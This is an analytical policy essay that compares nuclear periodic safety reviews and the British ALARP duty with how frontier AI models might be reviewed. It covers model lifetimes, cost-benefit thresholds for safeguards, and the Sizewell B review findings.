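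Customers may have little warning before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that a preview model may be withdrawn after about two weeks. It may also give less notice for safety or legal reasons. Sixty days is shorter than the three months that ONR's programme allows for just one step of a review, from the regulator's findings to its decision.

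Models can disappear from a particular product much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, although software companies could still use it through the API (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop GPT-5 on 17 February, six months after release. In July, GitHub announced that Copilot would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, at least five months before Anthropic could retire the model. Google released a preview agent in May 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 5 October. Since a safety case concerns a stated use in a stated setting, a review of GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT would have had nothing left to assess a year before a review of GPT-5.1 in the API.

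ONR's timetable fits these lifetimes badly. If OpenAI had submitted a full review of GPT-5 on the day it released the model, it would have had to complete the plan in August 2023, when GPT-4 was five months old. The regulator would have delivered its findings in May 2026, after the release of GPT-5.5, and reached its decision in August 2026, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement. The decision would have been useful for four months, until OpenAI shut the model down, but the deadline for finishing improvements to it would have been August 2028. On the same timetable, the regulator's decision on Claude Opus 4.1 would have come on the day Anthropic retired the model.

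### Changes behind an unchanged name

Release dates understate how much models change because a model's name does not always identify a fixed set of weights. Developers often offer a model under both a dated name for a particular version and an undated alias, which they can redirect. Some names end in "latest", such as two for security work in OpenAI's *Changelog*. These names normally point to the newest version, so a customer can receive a different model without changing anything.

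OpenAI's model retirements can confuse even professional users. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked whether the alias for GPT-5 mini would still work after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then point to. OpenAI's table now lists both names for shutdown. At the time of the thread, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but it now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had carefully tested GPT-5.5 as its next model would have seen the recommendation change before GPT-5 shut down.

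A product may also use more than one model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 later failed for a time, and the model returned with updated cybersecurity safeguards. 9to5Mac reports that software companies can now choose similar rerouting for requests that Anthropic's filters flag on Opus 5 or Fable 5. They can also change the model's tools during a conversation.

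A review of Fable 5's weights alone would therefore miss part of what users receive. Under Anthropic's present dates, the company could retire Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, from 28 May 2027, but it has promised to keep Fable 5 until at least 9 June. If it retired both models on the earliest dates, Fable 5 would need a new fallback model for its last 12 days, and part of the safety argument would change.

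Reviewers would need to record the exact version, instructions, tools, filters and fallback model they examined. Outsiders would struggle to check this record, because only the developer may know that an alias now points to a different version.

### The IAEA's reasons applied to AI

If the IAEA's reasons justify reviewing a reactor every ten years, they support a much shorter interval for AI, though some do so more strongly than others. The evidence is clearest for changes in technology. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test of the same name in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart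 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Many AI safety arguments depend on what a model cannot do. A review with a cut-off date in March could have recorded the kind of reasoning that ARC-AGI-3 tests as beyond the reach of current models, and it would have been badly wrong before the end of the year. The test would also have lost much of its value, because a test cannot show further improvement once models score close to 100%. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, though, and a high score is little evidence of whether a model could help build a weapon.

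Modifications to AI models also accumulate quickly. A developer can release eight more versions of a model within 15 months of the first, and change the filters, tools and fallback arrangements between releases. A nuclear plant, by contrast, keeps the same reactor from one refuelling to the next. People's use of the models changes too, because each new tool lets a model do something that earlier reviewers may not have considered.

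The hazards and surroundings of a developer's model can change even if the model stays the same, because competitors may release stronger ones. These releases could lower the extra risk from the older model, because a criminal would choose a better one, or raise it, because the criminal could use a new model to find ways around the old one's safeguards. A review would have to reconsider both possibilities whenever the wider market changed substantially, which at present is every few months.

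An early review is worthwhile because operating experience with an AI model accumulates quickly. Millions of people can use a model within days, so its developer may collect more reports of misuse in a month than a reactor operator does in years. However, rare failures and slowly developing harms may not appear before the next version arrives, and reviewers cannot assume that the next version will fail in the same ways.

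There is no obvious reason to expect an AI company's staffing and management to change every two months. The company can keep its lines of responsibility, its incident procedures and most of its safety staff through several releases. It may still change much faster than an electricity company, and ten years between reviews is far too long even for this slowest-changing part of an AI developer. The oldest chat model in endoflife.date's list, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from March 2023, so a ten-year interval that began with its release would still have more than six years to run.

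### The chance of finishing in time

A simple calculation, original to this comparison, shows how the speed of change limits the length of a review. Suppose a review takes D years, and changes serious enough to invalidate it occur at random, r times a year on average. If the review is divided into n short, equal periods, the chance of such a change in any one period is about rD/n, so the chance of no such change during the whole review is about (1 − rD/n)^n. As the periods become shorter, this approaches e^(−rD), where e is about 2.718.

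If a nuclear plant undergoes one invalidating change every ten years on average (r = 0.1 per year) and its review takes three years, the chance that no such change occurs during the review is e^(−0.3), or 0.74. If an AI model undergoes one every three months (r = 4) and its review takes one year, the chance falls to e^(−4), or about 0.02. To match the nuclear figure of 0.74, the AI review would have to finish in 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 years, or about 27 days.

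These rates are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how often events invalidate a nuclear review or an AI safety case. The rate would also depend on how serious a change had to be to count. If every new main version counted, the rate based on OpenAI's recent releases would be a little over six a year, and the time available would fall to about two and a half weeks.

The same model can be used to estimate how long the conclusions would stay useful. When changes arrive at random at a steady rate r, the average wait for the next one is 1/r, however long ago the last one happened. After finishing its review, a nuclear operator would have ten years on average before the next change, while an AI developer would have three months, even if its one-year review happened to finish before a change arrived. Spending a year to justify three months of use would be hard to defend unless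 the harm at stake were very large.

The formula's most important omission may be that developers choose their own release dates. If a developer released a new version every 91 days and started each review on release day, a 27-day review would always finish before the next release, leaving 64 days of use, while a 92-day review never would. The formula would give these reviews chances of 0.74 and 0.36 of finishing in time. A developer that coordinated its reviews with its releases could therefore do much better than chance, and better still by starting the review before release or agreeing to freeze the system while the reviewers worked.

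Real releases are less regular than this and sometimes come in clusters. GPT-6.1 Sol came one week after GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol came seven weeks after that. Discoveries by outsiders, such as new jailbreaks, fit the assumption of randomness better, though one published jailbreak often leads to others.

The formula also treats each change as invalidating the whole review. A new version of a filter may invalidate the tests of that filter without affecting the findings on incident reporting. How much of a review remains valid depends on how well the developer can trace each conclusion to its evidence.

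A new release also doesn't always invalidate a review of the old model. A hospital that uses a dated version of GPT-5 with fixed instructions may keep the same weights for 16 months. New attacks could still undermine the review's conclusions, but the rate for that hospital might be well below four a year. Four a year fits the newest model in a popular product much better.

Finally, the formula treats shorter reviews as better, regardless of whether reviewers can do the work properly in 27 days. They can run automated tests in that time, but they may be unable to interview staff, build new tests for a new danger or wait for an outside expert. Finishing before the next release does not help if the review misses the main hazard.

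### What lasts long enough to review

An AI review could examine a single model, a line of related models, the safeguards that several models share, or the organisation that develops them. The table below applies the same formula to each. The rates are again illustrative, and the order matters more than the exact values.

| Subject of the review | Assumed invalidating changes per year | Longest review with a 0.74 chance of finishing in time |
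|---|---|---|
| A single model | 4 | 27 days |
| The methods behind a model line | 2 | 55 days |
| Safeguards shared by several models | 1 | 110 days |
| The developer's organisation | 0.2 | 18 months |

A single model usually does not last long enough for anything like a nuclear PSR. One of two exceptions is a model whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can retire all the copies. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way in August 2025, and endoflife.date lists no end date for it. A long review of such a model could still give users and governments valuable information in its third year, although the developer could not repair the copies already in circulation.

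The other exception is a retired model that is released again. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past ones publicly available again at some point. The IAEA suggests that a PSR can support the decision to restart a reactor after a long shutdown, and a re-released AI model would need re-justification for similar reasons. Its weights would be the same, but attackers would have better tools and the developer might have replaced the original safeguards.

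A line of AI models lasts longer than the individual models in it. Anthropic has offered Opus models since early 2024, and reviewers might examine the training and testing methods that successive versions share. But a shared brand name is weak evidence of a common design. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o, formerly its main model, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family. Reviewing a line would make sense only if the developer stated which methods and limits all its models shared, and withdrew a new model from the review if it departed from them. This resembles the IAEA's condition for a generic review of similar reactors.

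Safeguards are a better subject for a long review. Claude Opus 5 launched with biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, so at least some of the evidence about them might carry over. Reviewers could spend several months on how the filters work, who maintains them and how they perform under attack. They could not assume that a filter would work equally well on every model. A more capable model might give dangerous help in a form that the filter did not recognise, and Anthropic offers approved security users a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Each new combination of model and safeguards would need its own tests.

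Only a review of the developer's organisation could come close to the nuclear review in length and breadth. Reviewers could examine how the company decides on releases, whether safety staff can delay one, how it learns from incidents and how it controls changes. They might take a year or more and the company would still be recognisable when they finished. Reviews would have to happen much more often than every ten years, perhaps every two or three, and a merger or major reorganisation should bring the next one forward.

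The IAEA's advice on replaceable reactor modules supports this choice, since it ties the review interval to change across the whole plant and not to the replacement of one part. But the analogy has a serious weakness. A replacement module may be identical to the old one, whereas developers usually release a new model because it can do more. A favourable review of a company would not show that its latest model was safe, because a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

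The full review should therefore cover the organisation, the shared safeguards and any methods the developer commits to using across a model line. Each new model would need a separate assessment, lasting days or weeks, in which reviewers check whether the full review's assumptions still hold and test whatever is new. The developer would have to complete this assessment before release, because many users might have moved on to the next version before a post-release assessment was finished.

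## Testing an old design against modern standards and ALARP

In a periodic safety review (PSR), the operator compares the plant with modern standards and decides which shortfalls to remove. In Great Britain, the ALARP duty requires it to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The worth of a safety measure depends partly on how many years the plant has left to run. A reactor may have decades left, while an AI model usually has little more than a year. A developer that applied the same test to one model at a time could therefore refuse almost any expensive safeguard.

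### From benchmark to decision

Suppose an old reactor has two emergency generators in one room, so a single fire could disable both. Designers today would put them in separate rooms. In the periodic safety review, the operator has to identify this difference, judge how much it matters and decide what to do about it.

The operator first chooses its benchmarks. ONR advises discussing them with ONR or the company's internal regulator before the work starts. The usual benchmark is relevant good practice. ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, defines this as the controls that typically reduce risks to ALARP in similar circumstances. These can be equipment, training, maintenance schedules or methods of analysis. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, so an operator doesn't have to match the best plant in the world.

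ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice approved by a regulator come first, followed by published regulatory guidance, then other written standards from governments, standards bodies and industry, and finally well-established unwritten practices. ONR discourages operators from mixing standards when one authoritative standard covers the whole subject. An operator that mixed them could pick the easiest clause from each.

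The operator then compares the plant with these benchmarks, including standards newer than the plant. Staff walk round the plant to check that the safety case describes what is there. They also look for shared causes of shortfalls, such as poor maintenance or obsolete parts.

The operator then ranks the shortfalls. The shared generator room would rank high, because a fire there could leave the reactor without power for cooling. ONR wants the operator to favour solutions that reduce risk the most, and an upgrade to the electrical supply might deal with several shortfalls at once. The operator can also weigh the findings against other safety work on the site, so that a minor shortfall does not delay the removal of a larger hazard elsewhere.

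For each important shortfall, the operator lists its options, starting with the safest. It could move one generator to another building, build a fire wall between the two, install sprinklers or send staff on fire patrols. ONR prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, and engineered safeguards to instructions for staff. The operator should also consider partial measures and combinations, such as starting fire patrols immediately and continuing them until the wall is finished.

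Finally, the operator implements the safest reasonably practicable option or explains why it will not. For ONR, the explanation comes down to what more the operator could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do so. A long wait for specially made equipment can justify a late improvement, but inspectors should check that work continues. If the operator has not carried out a recommendation from its previous review, ONR expects a very strong ALARP argument for the delay.

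### Grounds for refusing an improvement

ONR's 2022 guide gives three arguments that an operator might use to refuse an improvement:

- The improvement would help only during normal operation, the operator could not finish it before the plant shuts down for good, and the operator has guaranteed the shutdown date, for instance in a letter to ONR.
- Changing the plant to meet the modern standard is physically impossible or impracticable.
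- The money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

Without a guaranteed shutdown date, the operator must assume at least ten more years of normal operation in its ALARP argument. This prevents it from refusing an expensive improvement because the plant will probably close in four years, then running the plant for another decade. An operator that guarantees a date gives up the option of running the plant for longer.

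Under its October 2025 guide, ONR may accept arguments of this kind if they meet further conditions. The closing date must be irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead, and the plant's remaining life should be short compared with its design life. The operator should monitor the plant carefully and use current data and standards in its ALARP argument. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running the plant, however soon it is due to close, unless stopping would be more dangerous.

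An operator with good reason to reject an upgrade should still consider lesser improvements. For example, if it cannot put its generators in separate buildings, it should consider a fire wall between them.

### The cost test

The test of gross disproportion can be written as a simple comparison. The operator must adopt a measure unless

C > F × B × T

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the yearly reduction in risk expressed in money, T is the number of years over which the measure would help, and F is the disproportion factor. This is a simplified version of the reasoning that ONR describes, and it leaves out the discounting of future costs and benefits.

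To estimate B, analysts multiply the yearly likelihood of an accident by the harm it would cause, with and without the measure, and take the difference. They use standard money values for deaths and injuries, and if an accident would affect people off site, they usually add the costs of clean-up and wider economic damage. C can include lost profit as well as the cost of buying and installing equipment. But if the work only lengthens a planned shutdown, the operator may count only the profit lost on the extra days.

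ONR holds operators to the same standard whatever their size or ability to pay, although it sometimes accepts that having to prioritise work adds to the time or trouble a measure involves.

No law fixes the value of F. ONR cites John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Locke suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher.

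*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government, describes a similar sliding scale for proposed nuclear installations. In practice, people apply a factor of ten where the risk is at the upper limit of what ONR considers tolerable, and a factor of one where it is low enough to be broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, HSE sets these boundaries at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. A factor of one makes the test an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit.

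### One model or ten

Suppose a safeguard costs £6 million and reduces expected harm by £0.2 million a year, for example by preventing an accident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 years on average and cause £2 billion of harm. Let F be 5.

If the safeguard protects a reactor for ten years, the threshold is 5 × £0.2 million × 10, or £10 million. The safeguard costs less than that, so the operator must install it, even though its expected benefit over the decade is only £2 million. If the same safeguard protects an AI model with one year left, the threshold is £1 million and the developer may refuse to install it.

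The table shows how the threshold changes with F and the length of use. The owner must install the £6 million safeguard wherever the figure is 6 or more.

| Years of benefit | F = 1 | F = 2 | F = 5 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.2m | £0.4m | £1m | £2m |
| 6 | £1.2m | £2.4m | £6m | £12m |
| 10 | £2m | £4m | £10m | £20m |

The developer would not have to install the safeguard for a one-year model under any of these factors. F would have to be 30, three times the highest figure that Locke suggested. Discounting at 5% a year would not change the one-year and ten-year answers at F = 5, because the ten-year threshold would fall to about £7.7 million, which is still more than the safeguard costs. The six-year threshold would fall from £6 million to about £5.1 million, so the owner could refuse to install it.

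Now suppose the developer replaces its model every year for ten years, and each successor inherits the safeguard. If the developer assesses all ten models together, the benefit lasts ten years, the threshold is £10 million again, and it must build the safeguard, even though the price and yearly benefit haven't changed. A developer that assessed each model separately could refuse every year, and the public would go without the safeguard for the whole decade.

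Nuclear operators could reach the same result by repeatedly postponing closure. An operator with five years left could refuse the safeguard under a £5 million threshold. If it then extended the plant's life by five years, it could refuse again, although a ten-year calculation at the start would have obliged it to pay. The rule about guaranteed shutdown dates prevents this. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its main principles for judging safety cases, also tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator keeps extending a period of heightened risk because it has not finished the work that would end it.

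Other parts of ONR's guidance support assessing the whole line. ONR expects operators to assess a multi-year project over its full duration. British law also places the duty on the employer, so replacing a machine does not end the employer's responsibility for the hazard. By analogy, an AI developer that plans to keep offering models with a particular dangerous ability should assess the safeguard over the whole period it expects to offer them.

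A calculation for a whole line of models needs more information than one for a single model. If adapting the safeguard costs £0.3 million for each of the nine successors, the total cost is £8.7 million, which is below the £10 million threshold, so the developer must still build it. At £0.5 million each, the total is £10.5 million and the developer may refuse. If attackers learn to defeat the safeguard after four years, the threshold falls to £4 million. More capable successors could do more harm, which would make the safeguard more valuable. An average yearly benefit of £0.4 million would double the ten-year threshold to £20 million.

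The developer can also share a safeguard among models it offers at the same time. If six one-year models each benefited from it by £0.2 million, the threshold would be £6 million and the developer would have to build it. A developer that wanted to avoid the expense would therefore have a reason to treat its models as unrelated.

In Britain, ONR lets a company that builds several reactors to one design reuse its ALARP arguments from one reactor to the next, provided the overall risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the company takes account of what it has learned. This is only a partial precedent for AI, because a successor model is rarely a copy of the previous one. Before reusing its arguments, a developer would have to check that inherited safeguards still worked and that its earlier reasons for rejecting other safeguards still held.

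An AI regulator could adapt the rule about guaranteed shutdown dates. The developer would have to count a safeguard's benefit over a fixed number of years unless it guaranteed that it would withdraw the model and release no successor with the same hazard. Ten years would be hard to defend in a field that changes so quickly, but with a five-year period the threshold in the example would be £5 million and the developer could refuse the safeguard. The regulator should set the period before anyone knows which safeguards that period would make compulsory.

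### What the calculation cannot settle

ONR does not expect a cost-benefit calculation in most ALARP arguments, and never accepts one as the whole argument. An operator cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. It also cannot use one to reject relevant good practice, unless it offers an alternative that is at least as good. If the inputs are uncertain, the operator should show how changing them affects the result. According to Fingleton, HSE also generally starts from good practice and expects numerical comparisons only in some cases. Fingleton wants operators to use these comparisons more often.

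For an AI safeguard, the uncertainty in B could easily matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose experts agree only that the yearly benefit is between £0.02 million and £2 million. With F = 5 and a ten-year line of models, the threshold is between £1 million and £100 million, so a developer and a regulator could both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions about a £6 million safeguard.

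Counting lost profit would also make safeguards easier to refuse. If installing the safeguard delayed a popular model by two weeks and cost the developer £20 million in profit, the total cost would rise to £26 million, and the developer could refuse even on a ten-year calculation. ONR's rule about planned shutdowns would help, because a developer that could build the safeguard while finishing other work on the model would have no delay to count. But developers of the most commercially successful models would still have the strongest financial argument against any safeguard that delayed release, and these models may also reach the most people.

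### When good practice keeps moving

AI has few settled standards, which makes the ALARP duty harder to apply. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*, a set of principles for operators and regulators, explains that nuclear operators usually meet the duty by showing that they apply established good practice. They rarely work out what is reasonably practicable from first principles. An operator can point to a standard for separating generators, for example, but an AI developer has much less to point to when deciding how much testing is enough before it lets a model run code unsupervised.

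Nuclear standards also change slowly enough for a review to use them. ONR's current Safety Assessment Principles date from 2014 and were revised in 2020. In September 2025, ONR announced that it had begun a new revision and planned to publish it in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). It later moved publication to December, although it used AI to help with the drafting. OpenAI released eight main versions of its general-purpose models during the same period.

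Good practice could therefore change during an AI review. When the review starts, careful developers might filter users' requests to a model. By the time it finishes, they might also monitor every action the model takes on a user's computer. The reviewers would have compared the model with an outdated benchmark, and the developer could truthfully report no shortfalls against it.

Reviewers would never finish the comparison if they updated the benchmark every day. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* makes the general point that any continuously updated system needs a fixed configuration when someone assesses it. AI reviewers could fix both the version of the model and a cut-off date for the list of good practices. Before the developer acted on the results, reviewers could check whether anything new would change a high-ranking finding.

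There appears to be no published analysis of how ALARP would work for frontier AI, so the arguments here are original. One objection is that ALARP needs stable good practice and risks that can be estimated. Without good practice, the developer cannot know when it has done enough, and the regulator cannot say what is missing. Without an estimate of risk, neither can show that a cost is grossly disproportionate. The developer could then dispute what the duty requires, and the regulator would have no firm basis for a decision.

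A defender of ALARP could reply that it is a duty to keep asking what more can be done, and that it never depended on fixed standards. The main court ruling behind it, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, dates from 1949, before Britain had a commercial nuclear power station. ONR describes the test as mainly qualitative and expects good practice to change as knowledge and technology improve. In novel cases, ONR treats existing practice only as a starting point for a more detailed argument. Where standards are missing, the operator therefore has to compare its options more rigorously.

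The reply is convincing that the duty could apply to AI, but less convincing that a regulator could enforce it. Suppose a developer monitors one product for misuse but not another that runs on the same model. An inspector can ask why not, and no one needs a value for F to see that "it would be inconvenient" is a poor answer. But if experts disagree about whether a £500 million programme to understand a model's internal workings would reduce the risk at all, asking the developer why it has not run one will not settle whether it should.

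For such cases, an AI regulator could borrow from ONR's draft principles. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR says inspectors may concentrate mainly on the hazard, that is, on how bad an accident could be, without relying on an estimate of its likelihood. A regulator could then demand a fuller justification for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon than for one that might write an offensive email. The regulator would still have to use judgement about the most expensive safeguards.

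It would also have to decide when one developer's new safeguard becomes good practice for the others. If this happened immediately, every company would have to copy the richest one's latest safeguard, whether or not it reduced risk. If it happened only after every company had adopted the safeguard, they could keep the standard low by all declining to adopt it. ONR's distinction between good and best practice rules out the first approach, but it does not settle how many companies must adopt a practice before it counts as established.

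### The British dispute over ALARP

Britain is now debating whether rising standards have gone too far in its nuclear industry. In November 2025 the economist John Fingleton delivered a review of nuclear regulation with 47 recommendations. He argued that ALARP sometimes forces risks ever lower, even when the benefit is negligible. Designers of a new plant add a feature, regulators and operators come to treat it as good practice, and the next plant must then match or exceed it. Operators often agree to the extra safety work because they expect a dispute with the regulator to take more effort.

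One of his examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese-American design that ONR assessed for use in Britain. Its designers had put the spent fuel pool on the upper operating deck, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected because operators at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design, may lift fuel no higher than 30 centimetres. One suggested alternative was a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the dispute had added significant time and cost.

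Fingleton also criticised ONR's dose objective for people living near a nuclear site. The regulator started from a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which it considers broadly acceptable. It then assumed that a dose of one sievert adds a 5% risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk falls in proportion at lower doses. Dividing the first risk by the second gives the objective of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. An average person in Britain already receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

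Defenders of the objective answered that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Fingleton replied that operators and inspectors both treat it as a target. He also pointed out that regulators lowered their dose objectives in 2006 because typical doses had fallen, not because radiation had proved more dangerous. This is good evidence of a ratchet. His case studies are harder to assess because the review does not directly cite the evidence behind them. They also concern new designs and buildings, so they show little about how ALARP works in a PSR of an old plant.

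He proposed that the government direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. He also proposed that the government replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, which would take into account whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. In support, he quoted Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, who had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

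Fingleton did not give a numerical value for a proportionate cost. If "proportionate" means F = 1, the ten-year threshold in the earlier example would fall from £10 million to £2 million, and the operator could refuse the £6 million safeguard. Removing the word "gross" could therefore matter as much as changing the unit of assessment.

The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle, but was more cautious about this one. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to consult and then define gross disproportion in legislation, without reducing the protection of workers or the public. It asked an expert panel to consider what counts as tolerable risk and whether to adopt Fingleton's presumption about very low risks. The legal dose limits and the assumption that risk is proportional to dose would stay.

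The government also plans to let ONR take account of national security, climate and economic growth. Five months earlier, ONR had told its inspectors that it had no lawful authority to weigh matters such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". If an AI regulator had a similar power, developers could argue that its decisions should take account of a model's benefits to medicine or the economy.

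ONR has also changed its own guidance, publishing a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, on 30 September 2026. In its announcement, reprinted alongside Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, ONR stresses that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that no law prescribes, and that inspectors may draw on good practice from other industries. ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* reports that ONR has also set up a team to correct misunderstandings of the concept through workshops for inspectors and industry.

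The most concrete change is in the draft Safety Assessment Principles. ONR's consultation paper (2026) proposes renaming the "basic safety objectives" as "regulatory focus levels" so that nobody mistakes them for targets. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once an operator meets these levels. The level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people off the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for employees who do not work with radiation.

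ONR bases the new off-site figure of 0.1 mSv on likely doses around nuclear sites and on how accurately people can measure them. Under the assumption behind the old figure, that dose corresponds to a yearly risk of five in a million. In the same draft, ONR still sets the boundary of broadly acceptable risk at one in a million. The difference in danger is tiny, but ONR would stop pressing for improvements at five times its own boundary. Below that level, the operator would still have a legal duty to reduce risks to ALARP.

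The consultation ran from July to September 2026. ONR said it would update the risk levels after receiving the expert panel's findings, which had been due in June. It does not appear to have published the final principles by 5 December. Supporters of reform are impatient. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September.

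Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the whole programme rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. In their policy brief in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they also criticise the government for never comparing nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect military pressure, because civil nuclear spending helps sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear-powered submarines.

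Their complaint about trade-offs has some merit. The government promises faster and cheaper projects with no loss of protection, which is possible if the measures that operators abandon were useless, as the 230-metre ramp may have been. But the disproportion factor is meant to make operators pay for safety beyond the point where costs equal benefits, so a weaker test would also let them refuse some measures that reduce risk.

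An AI regulator could try to avoid a ratchet by setting a level of risk below which it would stop asking for improvements. ONR's proposed level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is one in ten million a year. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses the same frequency for AI events that kill 1,000 or more. But ONR allows inspectors to stop at such a level only if the risk estimate is credible. Until AI developers can produce credible estimates, a regulator could not reliably tell whether a model had reached the level.

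## What reviews have found and missed at real plants

In January 2025 ONR rejected parts of the third periodic safety review (PSR) of Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, although it found no immediate danger. ONR published its reasons in detail, so outsiders can see what an experienced operator's review found, what it missed and what happened next.

### The third review of Sizewell B

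The operator, the French energy company EDF, began the review in 2021 with a cut-off date of 1 April that year, according to ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025). It submitted the result in January 2024 to support operation from 2025 to 2035. ONR reached its decision a year later, almost four years after the cut-off date.

EDF's review of Sizewell B covered everything at the plant that matters for nuclear safety except the dry store for spent fuel, which will have its own review by 2027. EDF organised the work by the IAEA's safety factors. Staff walked round the plant, compared it with changed codes and standards, studied maintenance and operating experience, and reviewed the safety case. At its older gas-cooled reactors, EDF spreads part of the safety case work over smaller reviews during the ten years, but at Sizewell B it left all of it to the end.

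EDF found nothing it had to fix before ONR's decision. It listed 42 recommendations significant for nuclear safety and 295 lesser ones, and concluded that the plant was safe to run until 2035. Its internal assurance team had examined the review, and its nuclear safety committee had supported it.

ONR then made 15 assessments, in subjects from electrical engineering to human factors. Inspectors visited the plant, questioned staff and sampled documents. They judged the review adequate in 12 subjects and inadequate in three: fault studies, internal hazards and external hazards. ONR's 16 findings, each of which requires more work from EDF, fall into these groups:

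| Subject | ONR's verdict on the review | Findings | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic safety analysis | Adequate | 5 | Outdated models of fires, pipe failures and severe accidents |
| Internal and external hazards | Inadequate | 4 | Flooding, heat, climate change and unfinished work from the previous review |
| Fault studies | Inadequate | 2 | Little evidence of comparison with modern standards |
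| Structural integrity | Adequate | 2 | Metal fatigue, and a coolant pump repaired before the plant opened |
| Radiological protection | Adequate | 1 | Rising radiation doses to workers |
| Leadership and management | Adequate | 1 | Reliance on single experts, and loss of experience |
| The review process | Not assessed separately | 1 | Late improvements and no interim reviews |

An "adequate" verdict could still come with serious criticism. The chemistry inspector found "significant shortfalls" and little analysis against modern standards, but accepted that part of the review on condition that EDF dealt with the problems in time. ONR gave seven of the 15 assessments an amber rating, which means it wants improvement.

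In fault studies, engineers work out how the plant would respond if something failed. EDF argued that its original analysis, about thirty years old, was still essentially fit for purpose, and that its earlier PSRs had already considered the standards of their day. The inspector answered that this was not evidence about today's standards. If an operator could rely on old comparisons, it would never have to repeat the central step of a PSR, the comparison with current standards.

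The hazards inspectors similarly complained that EDF had not used the best available data to work out how severe a flood or heatwave the plant should withstand, and had given little attention to climate change. The PSR had also missed errors in the external hazards safety case that people recognised later, and ONR asked EDF to consider finding out why.

EDF had reviewed its equipment and staff better than its assumptions about the hazards they might face. All the engineering assessments were favourable, and the human factors inspector praised the review as systematic and thorough. The hazard assumptions matter because even a pump in excellent condition is little help if a flood rises higher than the designers assumed.

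ONR took account of events after the cut-off date. Workers' radiation doses had risen since the period EDF reviewed, so one inspector asked for a plan to reduce them. Another inspector doubted EDF's staffing plans but dropped the objection after reading a strategy EDF had written after the cut-off date.

### Ten years of unfinished improvements

ONR issued its decision on Sizewell B's second PSR in January 2015. Its guidance gave EDF two more years to finish the improvements unless there was a strong case for taking longer. Ten years after the decision, EDF had not fully dealt with some of the safety-significant recommendations.

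Two of these concerned possible flooding from the essential service water system, which supplies cooling water to safety equipment. EDF's third review repeated the one about the condition of pipework in a tunnel, so the PSR process had found the same problem twice without getting it fixed.

EDF admitted it had been too slow. It reassessed the unfinished items and concluded that none needed an immediate response and that the risk was lower than at the second review. This may well be right, but EDF was judging whether its own missed deadlines mattered. ONR put the most important items under its own supervision. EDF also had to investigate why it had not learned from reviews of its gas-cooled reactors, where ONR had already found some of the same shortfalls.

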